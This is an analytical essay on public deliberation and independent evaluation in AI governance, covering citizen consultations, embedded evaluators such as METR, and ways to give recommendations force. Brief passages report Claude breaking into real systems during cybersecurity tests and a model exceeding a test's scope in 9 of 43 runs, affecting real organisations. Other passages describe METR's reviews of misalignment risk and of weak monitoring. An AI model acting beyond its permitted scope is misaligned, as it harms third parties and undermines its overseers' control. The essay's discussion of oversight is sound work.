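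A survey with fixed answers can miss what people would have said in their own words. In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by a version of Claude that asked set questions and followed up on the answers. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. Claude then labelled each person's interview with one main hope and any number of worries, and picked out quotations for staff to review.

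The most common hope was to do better work (19%), and the most common worry was that AI is unreliable (27%), followed by jobs and the economy (22%). The follow-up questions were useful because many people began by talking about productivity and said they wanted more time with their families only after the interviewer asked why.

The interviews were not deliberation, because participants didn't hear or answer one another. The question about hopes was what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand. That is a fair way to learn what customers want, but it doesn't prompt anyone to say that a technology should not exist.

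The bigger difficulty is that only Claude users took part. A random sample of humanity that size would have had a margin of error of about 0.35 percentage points, but a sample of users can be much further off. Around the same time, Anthropic (2026) had the polling company YouGov question 51,993 Americans, including people who never use AI. Job loss worried 64% of them overall, 70% of those who don't use AI, and 54% of those who use it at work every day. A consultation limited to that last group would have underestimated worry about job loss by ten points, nearly 30 times the 0.35-point margin, and more respondents from the same group would not have corrected it.

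Consulting only AI users distorts the answers to some questions more than others. The 6% who use AI every day both at work and at home support government involvement about as much as everyone else (74% against 71%), but they are much less inclined to say that AI development should slow down or stop. An AI company that surveyed only its users could therefore learn whether people want regulation but get a badly distorted answer about pacing. Weighting the answers by age and education would correct only part of the distortion, so organisers also need a separate sample of people who don't use AI.

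### What the companies did with the answers

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, used Polis to ask about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The researchers turned the statements with wide support into a constitution and trained an experimental model on it. In this method, called constitutional AI, one model scores another's answers against the written principles, and the second model learns to produce answers that score well. The researchers then compared the experimental model with one trained on rules written by Anthropic's staff.

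Saffron Huang and colleagues ran the experiment, which they called Collective Constitutional AI. They found that the public's model showed less bias than the other model on nine social dimensions, such as age and disability, and did about as well at language and mathematics. On contentious subjects, it tended to recast the matter in positive terms where the other model refused to answer. Landemore takes this as evidence that public input can make a model better. The results are good evidence that public input need not make a model worse, but the experiment compared only two documents, so the improvement may come from a few well-chosen sentences that a staff member could also have written. The researchers also decided how to turn hundreds of statements into a short text. Anthropic's staff did not repeat the exercise when they wrote the 2026 constitution.

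OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme, also from 2023, gave $100,000 each to 10 teams out of nearly 1,000 applicants to experiment with processes that could run online with at least 500 people. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, found that almost all the projects were variations on Polis, much like the example in OpenAI's call for proposals. One exception asked people to judge specific cases, such as how a chatbot should advise a tenant whose guest won't leave, because general principles seldom settle such questions. Another, run by vTaiwan and the think tank Chatham House, mapped the variety of opinions without seeking a consensus.

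OpenAI did not promise to use the results. Marci Harris of the civic technology group PopVox said that such exercises are "market research" when nothing is at stake. Most of the teams Moats and Ganguly spoke to had enjoyed the work and said OpenAI did not interfere, but many suspected that the company wasn't very interested in what they found. OpenAI later worked with members of a few teams. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could support.

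In August 2025 OpenAI reported that it had asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave. It said it had then changed some parts of its Model Spec, its counterpart to Claude's constitution, that they disagreed with. OpenAI chose the questions and decided which objections to accept, so participants could influence how its models behave but not whether it should build new ones.

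Moats and Ganguly prefer to start with a particular community and a practical task. They asked a group of teachers in Kolkata to have ChatGPT write quizzes, expecting complaints about Western examples. The teachers didn't mind these, but one worried that pupils across India would learn to predict the questions if every school used the same software. A vote on principles for AI would probably have missed this concern, though a handful of teachers is too small a sample to show how common it is.

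### Trials by public bodies

California's Office of Data and Innovation runs Engaged California, a public discussion platform that uses AI to organise what people write. It was first used to discuss rebuilding after the 2025 Los Angeles fires, and has since been used to discuss AI's effects on work and society, according to Gardels in *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late*. Tino Cuéllar, a former judge who helped design the platform, is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that his job there has influenced the platform, but the state would be wise to disclose who writes the questions about AI and who chooses the software.

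The London borough of Camden has tested a way to consult a large group and a small one in turn. *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, by the think tank Demos, describes the trial, which is part of Waves, a €1 million programme that Demos runs with several partners. More than 1,200 residents first said what would matter most to them if they or a relative needed care. Organisers then drew 41 of them by lot to reflect the borough's population, and this group discussed the subject in three online sessions. Next, the wider public commented on the group's ideas, and the group was then to meet again and reach conclusions.

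Camden also compared groups that had a trained facilitator with groups that mostly ran themselves, using software that prompted anyone who hadn't spoken. Some of the self-run groups sat in silence at first, but they improved with practice. Between 83% and 93% of participants, depending on the session, felt they had opportunities to contribute, though one participant noticed two others who hardly spoke and seemed nervous. Given the DeepMind experiment, a count of who spoke would be more convincing than the survey.

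The Waves design has an advantage over a single large consultation because residents who weren't selected can still object before the conclusions are final. Its weakness is that organisers selected the 41 residents only from people who had already answered a question about social care.

### Testing the three-tier plan

Landemore's plan of August 2026 would apply the same idea of alternating between groups to the whole world, starting with the largest group and the fastest method:

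- Within months, ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI would ask their users what AI should do for them, what nobody should ever allow it to do, and who should govern it. AI models would turn the answers into a draft constitution for AI, with regional differences shown.
- People would then discuss the draft with one another live online, with AI facilitators, and could replace parts of it.
- Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed a global assembly that could ratify, amend or discard the earlier text.

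The first tier is feasible. Each of the three services has about a billion monthly users, and Anthropic's interviews took a week. The second tier also has precedents. For example, Chowdhury notes in *Rethinking global governance with AI and deliberation* that Taiwanese forums on AI governance used Stanford's AI-moderated platform. A draft within months would also meet the time test. Landemore's main reason for this order is that the world would at least have a draft if the later tiers never happened.

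The first tier does worse on facts and representation. Users would answer without a briefing, which is fine for saying what they want from AI but a poor basis for judging how fast it should advance. None of the three companies offers its chatbot in mainland China, so the draft would leave out most people in a country that has about a sixth of the world's population and whose cooperation any agreement on pacing would need. A Chinese company could ask its own users the same questions, but they might not feel free to answer.

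Landemore concedes that the users would be unrepresentative, but replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them. The comparison is weaker than she suggests because such corrections can take too long. The US Constitution took effect in 1789 and did not guarantee women the vote until 1920. An AI constitution with a comparable fault would have to be corrected within a few years to be of much use.

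The order of the tiers creates another risk, because whoever writes the first draft usually sets the terms of the argument and people who join later tend to edit it. To find out how much this matters, organisers could give some assemblies the original answers without the draft. If those assemblies raised subjects that the draft had omitted, the global assembly would know to treat the draft with caution.

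### Who can check the summary

An AI summary of a million answers can mislead even if every answer is honest. Landemore cites The Economist's comparison of 25 leading AI models with the World Values Survey, which covers 88 countries. The models often expressed more extreme values than the average respondent, and some were more secular or more individualistic than any society in the survey. They also tended to underrepresent the world's moral diversity. A summary by such a model might present a religious objection to AI companions as a worry about mental health.

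An organiser can't tell from a model's own answers to a questionnaire how it will summarise other people's answers. Tessler and Bakker's team found no sign that a slant in the machine's statements explained how opinions changed, whereas Parisi and colleagues did find steering. Each system therefore needs its own test. An organiser could mix a few hundred invented answers, expressing known views in known proportions, with the real ones, check whether the summary reports them correctly, and remove them before producing the final version.

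Uncommon views need special attention. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, imagines 10,000 comments on a transport plan, of which 200 concern its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary might fold these into "community impact" or drop them. A random sample of 300 comments would include only about six of the 200, so an auditor reading it could easily miss the omission. Sampling separately by neighbourhood and language would make it much easier to spot.

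Who employs the auditor also matters. In the first tier of Landemore's plan, AI companies would put the questions, collect the answers and supply the models that summarise them, even though one of the questions is who should govern AI. Only 15% of Americans in Anthropic's survey trusted AI companies to make decisions about the technology, while 43% trusted independent experts. Landemore suggests using several models to critique the draft and recording where their critiques differ, but admits that a few companies would still control all the models. It would be safer if the companies delivered the invitations and an independent body wrote the questions and held the answers. That body could let accredited researchers repeat the analysis with other models, but it should not publish all the answers, because interviews like Anthropic's contain stories of illness and grief that could identify people.

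A public body is the obvious candidate for that role, but Weinberg doubts that many are ready. He argues that parliaments, councils and election authorities lack staff who can judge AI tools, so they write vague specifications that vendors interpret to suit themselves. He adds that they routinely give up the right to audit the software, and that there is no international standard for what they should demand. Weinberg doesn't count how many bodies fail in these ways, and California and Camden show that some can run a trial. But Camden had a think tank, several technology partners and a share of €1 million to help with a question about social care, which few councils could arrange for themselves.

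Weinberg wants governments to hire specialists, fund open-source platforms and agree on standards for certifying the tools, all of which will take years. Another of his proposals needs hardly any technical skill. Before a summary goes to decision-makers, the organisers show it to the participants, along with how the software classified what they said, and let them correct it. A small council could start by asking 100 participants, including some from every language group, whether they can find their own opinion in the summary.

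## Supplying evidence to deliberation and giving its results force

A summary in which every participant recognises their own opinion can still rest on wrong facts, and people in power can still ignore it. An assembly advising on whether companies should let AI systems run AI research, for example, would need to know how much AI already speeds up that research, and most of the evidence is inside a few companies. For the assembly's advice to have any effect, somebody with power over those companies would have to act on it.

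### What companies report about themselves

In 2026 Anthropic set up the Anthropic Institute, a research arm led by co-founder Jack Clark, to tell the public what the company learns from building frontier models. The Institute combines a team that looks for models' most dangerous abilities, a team that studies how people use AI, and a group of economists. In its launch statement, Anthropic said the Institute has information "that only the builders of frontier AI systems possess".

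The agenda Anthropic (2026) published for the Institute in May covers AI's spread through the economy, new threats and society's resilience to them, AI systems in everyday use, and AI-driven research. An assembly would want answers to several of the agenda's questions, including how to measure the speed of AI research from inside a company, how to hold a "fire drill" for a runaway acceleration, and whether governments or companies should have the power to slow one down. The Institute also promised more detailed information about how much AI tools have sped up Anthropic's work.

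Companies sometimes publish things that embarrass them. In its August risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models "low", up from "very low". It also disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. But that gap had ended in April, four months before the report came out. A company's own researchers have the best access and can publish quickly, but their employer decides what outsiders see and when.

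### Embedded evaluators since September

Amodei wanted embedded evaluators to check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training methods and its finished models. He said they should be able to publish key findings without the company's editorial control, and OpenAI soon promised them "editorial independence". Yet as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over publication, according to people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies worried that evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this account did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

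On 15 October Anthropic announced terms much closer to Amodei's promise. Six METR employees now have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what was redacted. Other evaluators get weaker terms. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

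OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of outside researchers' report on the Hugging Face attack and removed non-public data, according to РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*. The researchers said their main conclusions had not changed. An assembly should still ask to see what a company changed, because laypeople may judge a danger by a report's tone.

Preparing records for outsiders had already uncovered a missed incident before the six evaluators moved in. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how staff collecting transcripts for METR in August noticed a batch the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts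 and found no others as serious.

That search also shows how little six people can check by hand. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that a simple filter had flagged. Six people reading 100 each per day would have needed 42 years. Evaluators will therefore depend on AI to decide what they read, and should use another company's model for at least part of the work. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. He calls six researchers "a pilot", which seems about right.

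Gyges (2026) answers no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre it shares with some of those employees. It does not take payment for its evaluations, though companies give it free use of their models. The complaint about authority is the most serious because fixing it would require a law, not just donations and more careful handling of friendships.

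Accenture has a plainer conflict of interest. Its AI business, Faculty, was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has published an open letter arguing against such commercial ties. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, one of Anthropic's requirements is that evaluators have no financial or operational dependence on the company, which Accenture does not appear to meet.

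### What METR saw and what it could print

On 20 October, METR published its first review of the August risk report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The review relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, under terms agreed before the embedding began. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing.

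METR's reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of the company's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An assembly that heard only "METR agrees the risk is low" would miss the most important point, that the reassurance weakens as the models improve.

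For an assembly on AI-run research, METR's work published on 5 November would be more useful. METR spent about 11 weeks with internal data and interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration. METR warned that the result might hold only for well-specified tasks, which are easy to grade.

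METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the top that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in a post quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, saying that explaining the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". This is a good reason, but it means that the evidence an assembly needs to decide whether to slow AI could speed AI up. The redaction is also hard to reconcile with the Institute's promise in May to share more about the same subject, though McCandlish said that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis. An assembly could appoint two or three experts to read the redacted evidence in a secure room and report whether it supports METR's estimate.

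Evaluators and companies can also disagree about whether the same data should have triggered a warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought they had crossed it, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR also found that the public version of the risk report understated the acceleration.

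These reviews appeared 14 and 16 weeks after the date in July that the risk report describes. That delay is nearly half of the 34 weeks between AISI's two results. In its June progress report, METR (2026) argued that assessing a whole company at regular intervals is more promising than assessing one model when it goes on sale. Regular assessments would also suit an assembly, since organisers could schedule its meetings to follow one. Reviews can also improve what a company publishes. In May METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and then issued an updated review because it expected Anthropic to revise the text.

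### Government institutes and scientific panels

Governments pay their own testers, but so far those testers have relied on companies' goodwill to get the models. In November 2024 the American and British institutes published their first joint pre-release test of a model, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They did so under voluntary agreements, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. The model completed 36% of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks. Two years later, AISI was testing whether models could take over hardened networks.

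AISI has also reported on its own mistakes. On 4 August 2026 it disclosed that Claude Mythos 5 had taken actions beyond the scope of a test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately left the internet connected, which it no longer does. Admitting such mistakes makes AISI's evidence more believable, but the episode also shows that testing a dangerous model can do harm.

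Scientific panels are slower and have less access to the companies. About 100 experts, led by Yoshua Bengio, write the International AI Safety Report, which summarises published research without recommending policies. Its second edition came out in February 2026, two months before AISI reported that a model had, for the first time, taken over one of AISI's simulated company networks. The experts have also issued shorter updates because a yearly report goes out of date too quickly. The UN's panel has a broader membership but no better access to the companies, and the United States voted against its appointment.

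| Source | Access | Independence from companies | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company research arm | Best | None | Days to months |
| Embedded evaluator | Wide, with redactions | Partial, since the company can end the arrangement | Weeks to months |
| Government institute | Models that companies agree to share | High, though ministers control its budget | Weeks |
| International AI Safety Report | Mostly published research | High | Yearly, with updates |
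| UN scientific panel | Mostly published research | High | Yearly |

Assembly members could learn the basics from an international panel's report and then question an embedded evaluator and a government tester in person. If the two gave different answers, members should hear them together.

### Why a rival would not be reassured

A competitor deciding whether to slow down needs more than an honest evaluator, though that may be enough for an assembly of citizens. This is why Landemore and Tang object to letting companies appoint the evaluators and set the thresholds.

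Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival has slowed down. A strict evaluator would confirm 95% of real slowdowns and 10% of false ones. If that evaluator confirms the slowdown, the company's confidence should rise to about 90%. An evaluator who wants to keep the contract might confirm 60% of false ones, and then the same report raises confidence only to 61%. In the stag hunt described earlier, a company that values winning alone at 0.8 needs 75% confidence, so only the strict evaluator would persuade it. The company would still learn almost nothing if the rival had set itself a lax threshold, because an evaluator could truthfully report that the rival was within it.

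There is good evidence from another industry that it matters who picks the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues found in a 2013 experiment that these auditors reported 7% of plants above the limit for particulates, while independent checks put the true figure at 59%. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some readings rechecked. Those auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants cut their pollution.

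Frontier companies could copy the Gujarat scheme by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the evaluators. It would probably work less well than in Gujarat, because there is no agreed way to measure whether a model is misaligned, whereas a second inspector can measure a chimney's emissions again. Rivals could also test each other's models, since each has a strong motive to find faults. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reports that the two companies nearly agreed to do this. Neither method would satisfy Beijing unless Chinese experts helped set the thresholds and choose the inspectors.

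### Six ways to make a recommendation bind

Good evidence is wasted if nobody has to act on a deliberation's recommendations. The table lists ways to give those recommendations force, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Form | What happens if a decision-maker ignores it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Public norm | Others criticise it | The White House accord on outside audits |
| Duty to reply | It must still give its reasons in public | British ministers' replies to the Climate Change Committee |
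| Condition of government purchasing | A company loses government sales | Frazier's council |
| Legal trigger | A rule takes effect anyway | A ban on AI-run research above a measured speed |
| Binding referendum | Officials break the law | Ireland's vote on abortion |
| Treaty | Other countries can retaliate | The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

Stronger commitments are usually slower and harder to obtain. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI among the companies that signed the White House accord alongside Anthropic and OpenAI, but the accord has no clear rules about how auditors should work. A duty to reply to recommendations, which a frontier company could accept immediately, takes little more effort and achieves more. In Belgium's German-speaking community, which has had a permanent citizens' council since 2019, the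 parliament must explain why it rejects a recommendation.

A legal trigger is attractive for AI because legislators can debate it before the danger arrives, but whether it takes effect can depend heavily on how the law treats uncertainty. Suppose a law banned AI-run research at any company whose models were improving at twice the earlier rate. METR's central estimate for Anthropic was about 2, with a range of 1.3 to 3. If the law used the central estimate, the case would be borderline. If evaluators had to be confident that the rate had doubled, the ban would not apply, but if they only had to be unable to rule it out, it would already be in force. Choosing between these rules means deciding which mistake would be worse, and an assembly could do that well.

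The United States has no national referendum, but Californians can pass state laws by popular vote, and several frontier AI companies have their headquarters there. A treaty could cover companies that no single country can reach, but treaties can fail when they are needed most. North Korea, for example, announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### How Frazier's council would work and how it could fail

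In June 2026, Frazier proposed a People's AI Constitution Council whose decisions would take effect through government purchasing. Its 100 members, chosen by lot for two-year terms, would study AI for three months and then pick three of the model constitutions submitted to them. A company that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train its model on one of the three. CAISI would test how the resulting models behave, and could reconvene the Council and suggest amendments if AI progress made a constitution inadequate. After two years, a new Council would keep, amend or replace the three texts.

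No company would have to take part, which should make the plan easier to pass and to defend in court. Frazier expects few companies to give up federal business, and he thinks large firms and nonprofits would come to prefer models that meet the same standard.

The Council could choose well and still change nothing. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each submitted the document they already use and the Council picked all three, the companies would qualify without revising their documents. Requiring at least one text from outside the industry would help, as long as some company had a reason to adopt it.

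The voting rule matters too. If members cast one vote for each of three places, a united group of 51 could choose all three constitutions. Under a proportional method, any united group of 26 could be sure of choosing one. The proportional method is better here, because offering three texts makes little sense if the same majority picks them all.

A company could also comply with one product and carry on as before with the rest. Suppose federal contracts would earn it $300 million a year, and a special government version would cost $50 million to train and maintain. It would build the special version and leave its other models unchanged, as Frazier's plan allows. The public would then have shaped the AI that officials use, which is worth something, but not the AI that most people use. Any wider effect would depend on private customers wanting the government version.

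A future president could also drop the Council's conditions or add others that contradict them. Presidents can already set conditions on models' values without any council. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet his administration's standards of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". Congress would have to put the scheme in a statute to prevent a president from overriding it.

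A two-year term is also long. At METR's doubling time of 4.2 months, AI capability on software tasks would grow about fiftyfold before it ended. Frazier provides for this by letting CAISI recall the Council, but CAISI is part of the Commerce Department and may prefer not to reopen the matter. Thirty members should be able to call a meeting themselves. Even then, the Council would be choosing how models behave and would not have been asked whether companies should build more capable ones.

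### What became of the French and Irish recommendations

President Macron promised France's Citizens' Convention on Climate more force than he could deliver. Over nine months in 2019 and 2020, its 150 members, chosen by lot, made 149 proposals. Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or into regulations, but he rejected three straight away. When the main bill reached parliament in 2021, the news site Reporterre counted 10% of the proposals as taken up unchanged, 37% as weakened and 53% as rejected. The government counted many more as taken up because it included measures it had adopted in part.

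The members wanted to ban domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours, for example, but the law set the limit at two and a half. They gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. A referendum on adding the climate to the constitution never took place because the two houses of parliament could not agree on the wording. France still passed a major climate law containing some of the members' ideas, but many members felt cheated by a promise that the president had no power to keep on parliament's behalf.

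Ireland's governments promised less. The Constitutional Convention of 2012 to 2014, in which a third of the members were politicians, made about 40 recommendations, and the government undertook to reply to each report and have parliament debate it. Later assemblies consisted of citizens and a chair. Six of the proposals that went through these bodies have reached a referendum:

| Proposal | Year | Votes in favour | Result |
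|---|---|---|---|
| Allow same-sex marriage | 2015 | 62% | Passed |
| Lower the minimum age for presidents | 2015 | 27% | Rejected |
| Remove the constitutional ban on abortion | 2018 | 66% | Passed |
| Remove the offence of blasphemy | 2018 | 65% | Passed |
| Widen the definition of the family | 2024 | 32% | Rejected |
| Replace the clause on women's duties in the home | 2024 | 26% | Rejected |

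Three approvals out of six is a respectable record for constitutional change, but it is not a success rate for all the recommendations, because governments chose which ones to put to a vote. It is also hard to conclude from the last rejection that voters disagreed with the assembly, because the government had weakened the assembly's wording on the state's duty to support carers.

The abortion vote is the best example of a recommendation becoming law. Assembly members voted in April 2017, a parliamentary committee examined their report that autumn, the public voted in May 2018, and the new law took effect in January 2019. Parliament's own hearings gave politicians a chance to change their minds and take responsibility for the proposal, a chance the French process largely lacked. The process took about 20 months, which was fast for a constitutional change. It would be slow for a rule about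 AI-run research, because it is 2.6 times the interval between the AISI results.

### Whether people chosen by lot can bind an elected government

The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that citizens should not have to defer to an assembly they took no part in. Voters cannot remove its members at the next election. Its members may also have changed their minds for reasons the rest of the country has never heard, and the assembly would then no longer reflect public opinion.

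Defenders of sortition reply that a fair lottery gives everyone the same chance of serving, which elections do not, and that juries already send people to prison. But jurors apply law that elected legislators wrote, which weakens the comparison. Lafont's objection is convincing against an assembly that makes law by itself, but few people propose that for AI. In Ireland, elected politicians set up the assemblies and decided what to put to the vote, and the whole electorate made the final decision on the constitution.

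Where a referendum would take too long, a legislature could give an assembly's decision some legal force in advance. Congress could pass the law on AI-run research but leave one question to the assembly, such as how sure evaluators must be before the ban applies. The licensing commission would issue the assembly's answer as a rule after 60 days unless Congress passed a law to stop it. The commission would have to issue the rule because American courts might not let Congress give that power to private citizens. Elected politicians could still overrule the assembly, but they would have to do so openly and on the record.
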